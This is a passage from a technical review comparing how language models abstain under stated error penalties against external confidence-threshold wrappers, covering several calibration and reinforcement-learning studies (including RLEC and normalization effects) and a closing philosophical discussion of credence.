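For three of the four models, the check without a rule did better at penalties of 3 and 9 than the model's own decisions with the rule. For Claude Opus 4.5, the model's own decisions did better, clearly so at a penalty of 9. With the check, Claude still answered 20% of the questions wrong, compared with 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, so it repeated its mistakes more often.

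The check's weak point is that it releases the same answers at every penalty, so its coverage can't fall as the penalty for errors rises. A true wrapper would compare the threshold with the accuracy of the answers that pass the check, which was 87% for Gemini 3 Pro, 75% for GPT-5, 71% for Grok 4 and 63% for Claude. At a threshold of 0.9, it would withhold all of these answers and score 0, which beats every score in the right half of the table. To score above 0, it would need a finer measure of confidence, for instance one based on ten replies instead of two.

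### Why the two sets of models behaved differently

The models in one study abstained more as the stakes rose, while those in the other hardly changed how often they abstained. The studies used different wording, questions and models, any of which could have contributed to the different results.

The open rubric gives the threshold as a percentage, while Wang and colleagues gave only the points. Kalai and colleagues report similar performance in a small trial that penalized errors instead of rewarding abstention. However, their article's example of a penalty rule also gives the percentage, so the trial may not show how models behave when they have to work out the threshold from the points.

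Other work suggests that larger models, at least, do respond to a threshold stated as a percentage. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, abstained more as the instructed threshold rose. But the model gave its own confidence too little weight, since a one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about two thirds of a point in the threshold. According to Moon, GPT-4o did worse in the same study, abstaining on 47% of questions at a threshold of just 10%. The small models in Moon's study barely reacted to the same open rubric that changed the frontier models' behavior, so stating the percentage is not enough for small models.

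Model size might explain the difference. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller, cheaper models, such as the Flash, mini and nano versions, whereas Kalai and colleagues used flagships. The ability to reason at length can't fully explain it, because DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next kept answering instead of abstaining even with their thinking modes on.

Both studies tested GPT-5-mini. With no mention of a penalty, it left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more in the prompt, it gave wrong answers to at least 54% of the questions. Model size can't explain this contrast. The request for a best answer may have contributed, and so may the questions. SimpleQA asks for isolated facts that a model has to recall. Many exam questions can be worked through, and a model may be less likely to withhold an answer it has just reasoned its way to. Testing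 the same models with both wordings on both sets of questions would separate these explanations, but none of the three studies does so.

Scores alone can mislead here. Moon ran four small models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. At a threshold of 0.9, OLMo 3 7B scored −1.17, better than Gemini 3 Pro's −1.50 or GPT-5's −1.34 on the original SimpleQA questions, but only because it answered so few questions. It abstained on 88% of them at a threshold of 0.75 and 86% at 0.9, so raising the threshold did not make it abstain more. It also chose poorly which questions to answer, since it got all 24 of its answers wrong at 0.75.

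### A recalibrated wrapper against the "I abstain" format

Moon's comparison comes closest to testing the external threshold as an operator would build it. The wrapper took each model's answer from the prompt that forbids abstention and released it if recalibrated P(True) exceeded t. The self-abstaining policy used the open rubric with the extra line that names "I abstain" as a reply. Both policies were tested on the same 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, and the results below are averages over the 12 small checkpoints.

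| Threshold | Coverage: "I abstain" | Coverage: wrapper | Answers correct: "I abstain" | Answers correct: wrapper | U: "I abstain" | U: wrapper | Difference in U (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.16) |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) |

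As the threshold rises, the share of questions the wrapper answers falls from 46% to 4%, while the models answer 7% to 9% at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the models withhold many answers that have a 60% or 70% chance of being correct and would earn points on average. The wrapper scored higher for all 12 checkpoints at this threshold.

About 82% of the models' answers are correct at every threshold. At 0.75, that accuracy scores slightly better than always abstaining, and Moon found no clear difference between the two policies. At 0.9, the same accuracy loses points, and the wrapper has a small but statistically detectable advantage. As the previous section noted, changing two or three grades per checkpoint would erase that advantage.

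Neither policy comes near the best possible result. The models answered about 47% of the questions correctly, so a policy that released exactly the correct answers would have a U of 0.47 at every threshold. The wrapper achieved 39% of that value at a threshold of 0.5, 10% at 0.75 and 2% at 0.9.

The wrapper also had the advantage of being fitted to labels from the test questions, although Moon split the questions into five parts and scored each part with a fit to the other four. Recalibration was essential, because with raw P(True) the average U at a threshold of 0.75 was −0.40.

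### When the labels come from other questions

Moon then fitted the recalibration on one of the two datasets and tested the wrapper on the other. The table shows the wrapper's U minus the "I abstain" format's U, converted from the published scores.

| Calibrated on | Tested on | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | PopQA | −0.05 (−0.12 to 0.01) | −0.28 (−0.36 to −0.13) | −0.00 (−0.23 to 0.02) |
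| PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.21 (0.15 to 0.25) | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.06) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.20) |

Calibrated on TriviaQA, the wrapper released 29% of its answers to PopQA questions at a threshold of 0.75. Its average score, U, was −0.26, compared with 0.02 for the "I abstain" format. At this coverage, a score of −0.26 implies that only about half of the released answers were correct, while the rule requires at least three quarters.

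The cause is a shift in coverage. Isotonic regression keeps the ranking of the answers (apart from ties), so changing the dataset that supplies the labels only moves the cut-off. A given value of P(True) meant a higher chance of being correct on TriviaQA than on PopQA, so the cut-off from TriviaQA was too lenient for PopQA. The cut-off from PopQA made the wrapper too cautious on TriviaQA, which does much less harm. The wrapper withheld some correct answers but still clearly beat the "I abstain" format at a threshold of 0.5.

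A prompt that looks best on familiar questions can fail on obscure ones, just as a cut-off can. In a further test, Moon used the TriviaQA labels to pick the best policy for each model from the plain open rubric, the "I abstain" format and always abstaining. At a threshold of 0.75, the "I abstain" format did best on TriviaQA for 11 of the 12 checkpoints, and the chosen policies beat the transferred wrapper on PopQA. At 0.5, the plain rubric did best on TriviaQA for 10 of the 12, but the chosen policies had an average U of −0.12 on PopQA, worse than the wrapper's −0.02.

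The two datasets differ in subject, difficulty and popularity all at once, so the experiment can't tell which difference did the damage.

### Which questions the models chose to answer

The wrapper's large advantage at a threshold of 0.5 could come from choosing better questions to answer or just from answering more of them. To find out, Moon compared the models' choices in the "I abstain" format with selection by P(True) at the same coverage, and scored both on the same set of answers.

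| Threshold | Mean number answered, out of 500 | Correct: model's choice | Correct: highest P(True) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 | 84.9% | 88.7% | 3.8 (−4.7 to 10.8) |
| 0.75 | 45 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 2.0 (−5.9 to 8.6) |
| 0.9 | 41 | 84.7% | 86.9% | 2.1 (−5.6 to 10.0) |

A random choice would have been correct 47% of the time. The models therefore chose well when they answered, and P(True) was not clearly better. At a threshold of 0.5, the selection loss is close to zero and nearly the whole gap of 0.13 is coverage loss. The models' decisions about when to answer partly track which answers are right, but the stated threshold doesn't change how many answers they give.

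With about 40 answers per checkpoint, the intervals are too wide to rule out a real difference of several points in either direction. The sign of the average also depends on the weighting. The table counts every checkpoint equally, but if checkpoints that answered more questions count for more, the model's own choice comes out very slightly ahead at all three thresholds. One version of Tulu 3 answered 147 questions at a threshold of 0.75, and its own choices were correct 9.5 points more often than those of P(True).

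Under the plain open rubric, where the models abstained less, the result was less stable. The models' abstentions withheld a correct answer more often than P(True)'s did, by an average of 6.8 points, but the interval runs from 1.2 to 12.2. For individual checkpoints, the difference ranged from 19 points in favor of P(True) to 29 points in favor of the model. Moon also tried a score based on asking the model, before it answers, whether it knows the answer. The models did better than that score by 5.9 points, though the interval just includes zero.

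Grading also had a large effect. Moon repeated the analysis with a simple program that matches answers against a list and applies the first-sentence rule for abstentions. Under that rule, only four checkpoints had enough abstentions left to compare, and for those four the advantage of P(True) grew from 9.7 to 29.6 points.

The larger figure is less reliable. In a blind check of 240 random replies, the language-model grader agreed with the final human-reviewed labels on 97% and the program on 84%. In a further sample of 60 replies on which the grader and the program disagreed, the labels matched the grader on 87% and the program on 10%. A second language model agreed closely with the main grader, but Moon did not use it to regrade every reply, so we don't know whether the second model would have given the same answer on selection. Moon takes these comparisons to show how sensitive such measurements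 are and draws no conclusion from them about how the models decide.

### Larger open models

Moon repeated the test at a threshold of 0.75 with eight other open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The plain-rubric column gives the published U. The other two columns were converted from the abstention-reward scale, and there are no intervals for the differences between policies.

| Model | Plain open rubric | "I abstain" format | Wrapper |
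|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.96 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.07 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The wrapper scored above zero for every model and beat the "I abstain" format for all but OLMo 3.1 32B. Its labels again came from the test questions. The two 32B models ran at reduced numerical precision, which lowered OLMo 3 7B's score by about 0.1 in a separate test, so small differences in the last two rows mean little.

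Only OLMo 2 32B did well under the plain rubric when it decided for itself when to abstain, and it slightly outscored the wrapper. It answered 64% of the questions and, judging by its score, got about 88% of those right. But it wasn't adjusting to the threshold, since it abstained on 40% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 37% at 0.9. Its usual abstention rate happened to suit a penalty of 3. With the same answers, it would score about −0.13 at a penalty of 9.

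## Training a model to follow a stated threshold

Most models that haven't been trained to follow a stated threshold answer at much the same rate whatever penalty the prompt states. Reinforcement learning can enforce the penalty during training. The model writes replies to a question, a program scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If the program deducts L points for a wrong answer, a model that maximizes its expected score will follow the threshold rule. The developer can train one model to handle every penalty by varying L from question to question and stating the matching threshold in the prompt.

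### A penalty in both the prompt and the reward

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to follow a stated threshold, using a method they called explicit risk thresholding. For each maths problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and subtracted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

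They then tested the model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The model had learned to abstain, but it did so about equally often at every threshold. It abstained even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and therefore often got fewer problems right than a model with ordinary training. The ratio of correct to wrong answers did not improve as t rose. Wu and colleagues thought the random thresholds made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

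### Training the confidence instead

Their next two methods take the threshold out of the model's hands. In the first, the model states a confidence c with each answer, and a wrapper withholds the answer if c is below t. The reward averages the result over all thresholds. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the scale where a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, a released answer earns y − t. The wrapper releases it at every threshold up to c, so the average is

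∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2.

The training reward is twice this, 2cy − c². At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer is correct with probability q, the expected reward is 2cq − c², which is highest at c = q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being correct. The Behavioral Alignment Score has the same property, but its penalty for a confident error is unlimited, while this reward never falls below −1.

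The second method takes the confidence score from a network called the critic, so the model doesn't have to state its confidence. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, trains the critic alongside the model to predict the reward from the text written so far. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, that prediction is an estimate of the chance of being correct. Wu and colleagues used the critic's prediction at the last token.

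They tested both on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems. In the table, squared error is the average of (c − y)², and lower is better. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the squared error of a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve | Squared error | Same confidence for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
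| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 36% | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Trained confidence | 40% | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Critic | 39% | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, untrained for this task | 68% | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Both methods produced confidence scores that predict well which answers are correct, without reducing accuracy. GPT-5's stated confidence was barely more useful than giving every answer the same score.

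The gain carried over only partly to SimpleQA's factual questions, which differ greatly from the maths problems used in training. The trained model's confidence ranked answers better than the original model's, with an area of 0.70 against 0.56, but it was far too high. The model was right on only 5.8% of the questions, and its squared error was 0.34, when a constant confidence of 5.8% would have scored 0.05. These results only partly support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. An operator would still need labelled factual questions to set the cut-off.

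### How normalization removes the penalty

These results left open whether a single model can learn to follow a stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that it can, and traced the earlier failure to a step in the training algorithm.

That algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of replies to the same question, often eight. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reply's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update promotes or suppresses that reply.

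Suppose six of the eight replies are correct and two are wrong.

| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Group mean | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.87 | 4.33 |
| Correct and wrong, after subtracting the mean | 0.5 and −1.5 | 2.5 and −7.5 |
| Correct and wrong, after also dividing | 0.58 and −1.73 | 0.58 and −1.73 |

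When a group contains only two different rewards, a penalty of 9 produces exactly the same update as a penalty of 1. If a share ρ of the replies gets the higher reward, their advantage is √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and that of the others is −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), neither of which depends on t.

The effect on abstention is clearest in groups of four abstentions and four answers, where the answers are either all correct or all wrong. With division by the standard deviation, an abstention gets an advantage of −1 if the answers are correct and +1 if they are wrong. Over many similar questions, these advantages cancel when the answers are correct half of the time, so the model learns to answer such questions if it is right more than half of the time, whatever threshold the prompt states. Without the division, the advantages are −1/2 and +L/2. These cancel when the fraction of correct answers is L/(1 + L), which equals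 t, as the rule requires.

A group that contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions still keeps some information about t after the division. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Groups in which every reply earned the same reward eventually dominated, and these have no effect on the model because every advantage is zero. Sampling 16 replies per question instead of 8 did not solve the problem.

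Their method, RLEC, subtracts the mean but does not divide. When they put the division back, the abstention rates at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 became almost identical again, which is good evidence for the diagnosis.

### Keeping large penalties under control

Without the division, the size of the penalty matters, and it grows without limit as t approaches 1. A few groups with a threshold of 0.9 can outweigh many with low thresholds and make training unstable. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b, where b is between 0 and 1.

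| | Correct, t = 0.5 | Wrong, t = 0.5 | Correct, t = 0.9 | Wrong, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −9 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.32 | −2.85 |
| b = 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

An abstention always earns 0. Multiplying every reward for a question by the same positive number only changes how much each threshold contributes to the updates. It does not change which reply has the highest expected reward, so answering is still better than abstaining exactly when q > t.

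With b fixed at 0, the model learned early to tell the thresholds apart, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 1, it hardly distinguished them. One reason is that at b = 1 a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one at every threshold, so subtracting the mean in a group without abstentions removes t completely. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training so that the model first learns to distinguish thresholds and then abstains at a steadier rate.

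The schedule matters less than leaving out the division. On the test questions, fixed values of 0 and 0.5 gave slightly higher average scores than the schedule. He and colleagues preferred the schedule because it reduced accuracy less, mainly on AIME, where the model solved 20% of the problems with the schedule and 16% with either fixed value.

### What the trained models did

He and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Half of the 30,000 training questions were maths problems. The other half came from HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs of supporting text with its questions. The version they used leaves out some of the necessary paragraphs. Most training thresholds were random values up to 0.9. The researchers prompted the model to work through the problem, assess its confidence, and reply "I am not sure" if it was below the threshold.

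Across eight sets of test questions, the smaller model abstained about 19% of the time at t = 0.1 and 49% at t = 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When the same model was trained with explicit risk thresholding, or with a fixed penalty of 1, its behavior hardly changed as t increased.

But 81% is below the 90% threshold stated in the prompt. At the matching penalty of 9, an answer that is correct 81% of the time has an expected score of 0.81 − 9 × 0.19 = −0.9. The model answered about half of the questions, so U is roughly −0.46, and abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

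Scores differ widely between subjects, which the average does not show. The next table compares the larger model with two alternatives trained from the same base model. One is ordinary reinforcement learning with no reward for abstaining. The other is RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues that trains the model to state its confidence, using the same reward as above, 2cy − c². A wrapper then compares the stated confidence with t. The scores are averages over thresholds from 0 to 0.9, with 1 − t points for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one, so a model that always abstains scores 0.

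| Questions | RLEC's accuracy when answering everything | Ordinary training | Trained confidence with wrapper | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95% | 0.504 | 0.500 | 0.504 |
| MATH-500 | 79% | 0.329 | 0.360 | 0.353 |
| AIME 2024 | 27% | −0.169 | 0.096 | 0.091 |
| HotpotQA | 67% | 0.222 | 0.218 | 0.258 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts from many fields) | 20% | −0.198 | −0.173 | −0.015 |
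| SimpleQA Verified | 8% | −0.309 | −0.311 | −0.132 |
| MMLU-Pro (science) | 77% | 0.300 | 0.355 | 0.336 |
| GPQA | 47% | 0.026 | 0.123 | 0.112 |
| All questions, larger model | 64% | 0.195 | 0.236 | 0.261 |
| All questions, smaller model | 57% | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.214 |

RLEC works well on maths. In a separate test on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, He and colleagues varied the threshold in steps of 0.01. As the threshold rose, the model abstained steadily more often, and its accuracy on the problems it answered generally met the target, even at thresholds between 0.90 and 0.95, which were above the range used in training. Raising the threshold from low values at first removed wrong answers and hardly reduced the number of correct ones.

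The larger model did much worse at recalling isolated facts. On SimpleQA Verified, it fell short of its accuracy target by an average of 0.368 over the ten thresholds. This implies that about 9% of the answers it chose to give were correct, compared with 8% when it had to answer every question. It lost less than the model with ordinary training because it had learned to answer less often, but it had learned almost nothing about which of these questions to answer.

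In the comparison with trained confidence, the wrapper scored higher with the smaller model and RLEC scored higher with the larger one. RLEC's advantage with the larger model comes from HotpotQA and the two sets of factual questions. On the two factual sets, never answering would have scored higher than either method. At equal coverage, the methods had similar error rates, with RLEC slightly better when all questions were pooled and the wrapper slightly better when every set was weighted equally. Most of the difference in score therefore comes from how many questions each method answered. The wrapper used the stated confidence without recalibration, so recalibrating it on some labelled factual questions might have closed much of the gap. He and colleagues trained each version only once, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

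RLEC also looks better on the paper's measure of missed targets, called "average overconfidence". For the smaller model, its average shortfall is 0.013, against 0.090 for the wrapper. But the measure counts accuracy as zero if a method answers nothing, so a wrapper that answers nothing at t = 0.9 and meets every other target gets exactly 0.9/10 = 0.090. The wrapper also got 0.090 on GSM8K, where the model was right 93% of the time, so it evidently withheld every answer at 0.9, which is excessive caution rather than overconfidence.

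RLEC has a clear practical advantage in fine control of the threshold. The confidence-trained model gave confidence values only in steps of 0.1, so the wrapper treated thresholds of 0.71 and 0.79 identically. RLEC also needs no wrapper and no labels after training.

### One penalty per model

An operator who knows the penalty in advance doesn't need to state a threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), by Mohamadi, Wang and Li, introduces Reinforced Hesitation, which keeps the penalty L fixed throughout training. The paper suggests values from 1 for homework help (a threshold of 0.5) to 100 for medical diagnosis (a threshold of 0.99). With L = 0, the method reduces to ordinary training.

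Dongsun Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that Mohamadi and colleagues' models beat an external threshold at high penalties when each was trained for a single penalty, while one model that read the penalty from its prompt responded only weakly to it. This is the main published result in favor of self-abstention over a wrapper. It also fits the diagnosis by He and colleagues, since a model trained for a fixed penalty doesn't have to learn how t changes the decision. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute the prompted model's weak response to limited capacity, but RLEC's results with a model of only 4 billion parameters make that less likely as a general explanation.

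Each model suits only one penalty, so if errors become more or less serious, the operator has to retrain or switch to another model. Training with abstention can also make a model always abstain, as happened in work by Che and colleagues that Moon cites. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are 0 and so are the advantages, which leaves no reward signal to move the model away from abstaining.

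### Training a judge of the answers

Terven and colleagues trained an answering model and a scorer for the wrapper. The scorer, called a selector, learned to predict from a question and a candidate answer whether the answer was correct. They replaced P(True) with the selector in the wrapper and recalibrated both scores in the same way.

The selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9%, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The error rate among answers released at the two thresholds combined fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The results at each threshold, with scores converted to U, show where the gain came from.

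| Questions | t | P(True): coverage | P(True): selective error | P(True): U | Selector: coverage | Selector: selective error | Selector: U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40% | 23% | 0.14 | 41% | 16% | 0.22 |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.00 | 21% | 11% | 0.05 |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 21% | 63% | −0.17 | 15% | 46% | −0.05 |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | −0.01 | 4% | 34% | −0.05 |

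In the first row, coverage is nearly equal and the selector made far fewer errors, so it had become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Nearly all of the extra coverage came at the 0.85 threshold. On NQ-Open, which was not used for training or calibration, the selector lost points at both thresholds.

Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the answering model in four variants, three times each. Training used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, so both test thresholds were new to the model. On TriviaQA, the untrained model with the threshold in its prompt averaged −0.141 on the scale where a correct answer earns 1 − t. The four trained variants averaged between −0.027 and 0.009, below the original wrapper at 0.024 and the selector at 0.042.

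All four variants therefore did much better than prompting, mainly because the model answered fewer questions and made fewer errors on those it answered. But none of the differences between the variants gave a consistent gain. The most relevant comparison is between a variant whose reward used the threshold in the prompt and one whose reward always used 0.75, whatever the prompt stated. The first did better in two of the three runs and worse in the third. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage fell by 2.0 percentage points in the first variant and 2.2 in the second, so there is no sign that matching the reward to the prompt taught the model to respond to the stated threshold.

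Dividing by the standard deviation can't explain the weak response, because Terven and colleagues had turned that step off. But their reward is the one He and colleagues call b = 1, which also failed to separate the thresholds in RLEC's tests. Terven and colleagues point out the same weakness, noting that if every reply in a group is an answer, changing t shifts all the rewards equally, and subtracting the mean cancels the shift. Their runs were also short, with 504 questions each, compared with 30,000 questions seen five times in RLEC. Either the reward or the short runs could explain the weak response.

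The contrast with the selector is clearest on 200 TriviaQA questions tested at six thresholds. As t rose from 0.60 to 0.95, the selector's coverage fell from 46% to 1%, while coverage for the variant with the matching reward fell only from 30% to 25%. About a quarter of that variant's answers were wrong at every threshold. The selector also took less time to train, with 1.9 hours for three runs against 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs. But this doesn't establish that training a selector is better in general, because the two approaches used different amounts of data and different training methods.

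### Teaching the decision by example

Moon used worked examples instead of rewards, which avoids the problems of normalization and unbounded penalties. The model was the final OLMo 3 7B, and the training set had 2,276 TriviaQA questions. For each question, Moon first used recalibrated P(True) to estimate the chance that the model's answer was correct. If the estimate exceeded the threshold in the prompt, the example reply was the model's own answer. Otherwise, it was "I don't know". The thresholds were 0.5 and 0.9. Some prompts instead gave no rule or forbade abstention, and for these the example reply was always an answer.

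A second version used thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows coverage on 1,000 test questions, alongside the coverage of a wrapper that used the same kind of estimate. Asterisks mark thresholds from the training examples.

| Threshold | Wrapper | Trained at two thresholds | Trained at four thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 68% | 17% | 64%* |
| 0.4 | 47% | – | 54% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 31%* | 27%* |
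| 0.6 | 27% | 4% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 18% | – | 7%* |
| 0.75 | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0%* | 0%* |

When trained on two thresholds, the model answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, the reverse of what the rule requires. It had learned what to do at the training thresholds, but not that a lower threshold permits more answers. The examples at 0.9 helped little because very few of them had an answer as the target.

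With four training thresholds, coverage fell steadily as t rose, including at thresholds absent from training, and only 0.1% of questions received decisions inconsistent with a fixed credence. The model scored a U of 0.084 at 0.4 and 0.048 at 0.6, both new thresholds. The wrapper still scored higher at 0.6 (0.079) and at 0.75 (0.036, against the model's −0.001). The second version also failed a test that Moon had set in advance. At each new threshold, its decisions matched the wrapper's decisions at that threshold no better than they matched the wrapper's decisions at a neighboring training threshold, partly because it answered fewer questions than the wrapper at most thresholds. It also had 50% more training examples than the first version, so the improvement may not come from the extra thresholds alone.

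The training had tied both versions' decision to abstain to one particular way of writing the prompt. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 1% to between 93% and 94% for the first version, and from about 6% to 93% for the second. Stating the rule as point penalties also raised coverage. The first version answered 32% to 42% of questions under penalties of 1, 3 and 4, and it answered no fewer as the penalty rose.

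Results with another model, Qwen2.5-7B, were more encouraging, though they come from a single run with 500 questions. After training at 0.5 and 0.9, it scored 0.088 at the new threshold of 0.75, up from −0.054 before training and close to the 0.10 of a wrapper that had labels from the test questions. Moon also trained the model to output the estimated probability as its confidence, and a threshold on that confidence scored 0.074. The same confidence training failed on OLMo 3, where two of three runs produced a model that gave 29% confidence for almost every answer.

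### What a trained policy may have learned

A model can respond correctly to a threshold without estimating whether its own answer is right. Suppose it learns from training that questions about capital cities are easy and questions about minor footballers are hard. It could then abstain on more topics as the threshold t rises, starting with the hardest, and could even meet its accuracy targets on familiar kinds of questions.

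Moon tested for this with three controls, comparing each with the first version of OLMo 3 at equal coverage. The trained model was better at choosing which questions to answer than a simple rule based on the dataset, the type of question and the subject's popularity. It was no better than a rule based on how often other models answered each question correctly, or than a copy trained on estimates of another model's chance of being correct. If the training had taught OLMo 3 to use its own knowledge, estimates about its own answers should have been more useful than estimates about another model's. Moon therefore concludes that the model learned a "difficulty prior", a general estimate of which questions are hard. This result may not hold for every model, because Qwen2.5-7B did choose slightly but detectably better when trained on its own estimates.

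He and colleagues ran no comparable control on RLEC. Some of what the models learned may not require a credence, since the text of a HotpotQA question with a missing paragraph can itself show that the evidence is incomplete. However, when they gave the larger model four times as much room to reason, its accuracy on AIME rose from 27% to 39%, and it abstained less on maths problems at a threshold of 0.9. Abstaining on a fixed list of hard topics would not produce that drop in abstention, although abstaining whenever the reasoning runs out of space might.

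The AIME tests could help distinguish these explanations, because He and colleagues sampled many replies to each problem at every threshold. If the model judges its own answers, its accuracy on a single problem should rise with t, as it withholds wrong replies and releases correct ones. If it judges only how hard the problem is, its accuracy on each problem should stay flat, and the overall gain should come from skipping hard problems. The published figures combine results from all the problems, so they don't show which explanation is right.

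## What a gap shows about whether models use their credences

When a wrapper scores higher than a model that decides for itself, one possible explanation is that the model has the relevant information but fails to act on it. Wang and colleagues draw this conclusion, arguing that models recognize the risk of error but can't turn that knowledge into a decision.

1. A credence is partly what guides an agent's choices when something is at stake.
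2. A wrapper can read from the model a usable probability that its answer is correct.
3. With the same answers and the same penalty, the model's own choices score worse than a threshold on that probability.
4. Therefore the model has the information but does not use it as a credence.

### Credence as a guide to action

The idea that credences guide choice comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, he treated the degree of a belief as a causal property, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Someone who is 90% sure of a date will bet more on it than someone who is 60% sure. What people do also depends on what they want, so Ramsey's theory pairs degrees of belief with degrees of desire, now called utilities.

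Ramsey thought the theory was only approximately true of people, and he soon revised it. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* drops the psychological reading and treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility. If a model ignores a penalty, it may lack a certain kind of internal state on the earlier reading, while the later reading implies only that its choices don't fit the theory.

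*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes a similar division among philosophers today. Mentalists hold that credences are real mental states that, together with utilities, cause behavior. Behaviorists hold that they are constructs an observer derives from an agent's choices. The argument above depends on the mentalist view. For a behaviorist, a model's credence is whatever probability best fits its choices, so a number that its choices don't reflect is not its credence. Keeling and Street think researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean it in the mentalist sense. They find it plausible that models have such states, but judged the evidence in 2024 inconclusive.

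### Choices don't reveal belief and value separately

A model might act on an accurate credence but place a higher value on answering than the stated score assigns. Its choices alone may not show this, because a change in its credence can affect them in the same way as a change in how much it values answering.

If q is the probability that an answer is correct, its odds are q/(1 − q), and the threshold rule is to answer when the odds exceed the penalty L. Suppose a calibrated wrapper assigns odds o to an answer. An overconfident model that triples these odds answers when 3o > L. Another model has accurate credences but counts only a third of the penalty, so it answers when o > L/3. The two conditions are equivalent, so the models make the same choice on every question at every penalty.

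A third model has accurate credences and counts the full penalty, but adds a point to the value of every answer, perhaps because its training rewarded helpful replies. The table shows the minimum probability of being correct at which each model gives an answer.

| Penalty | Stated threshold | Triples the odds | Counts a third of the penalty | Adds a point for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
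| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Varying the penalty can identify the third model, but telling the first two apart requires a different kind of choice, such as one between getting a point if the answer is correct and having a known 60% chance of getting a point. When an answer is really 50% likely to be correct, the overconfident model bets on its answer, while the model that discounts penalties takes the known chance.

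This test assumes that the model values the point. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that economists elicit people's credences with paid bets, but no one can pay a language model, and it is unclear whether one would care about money. A penalty in a prompt is therefore an instruction, which the model may or may not adopt as its own goal.

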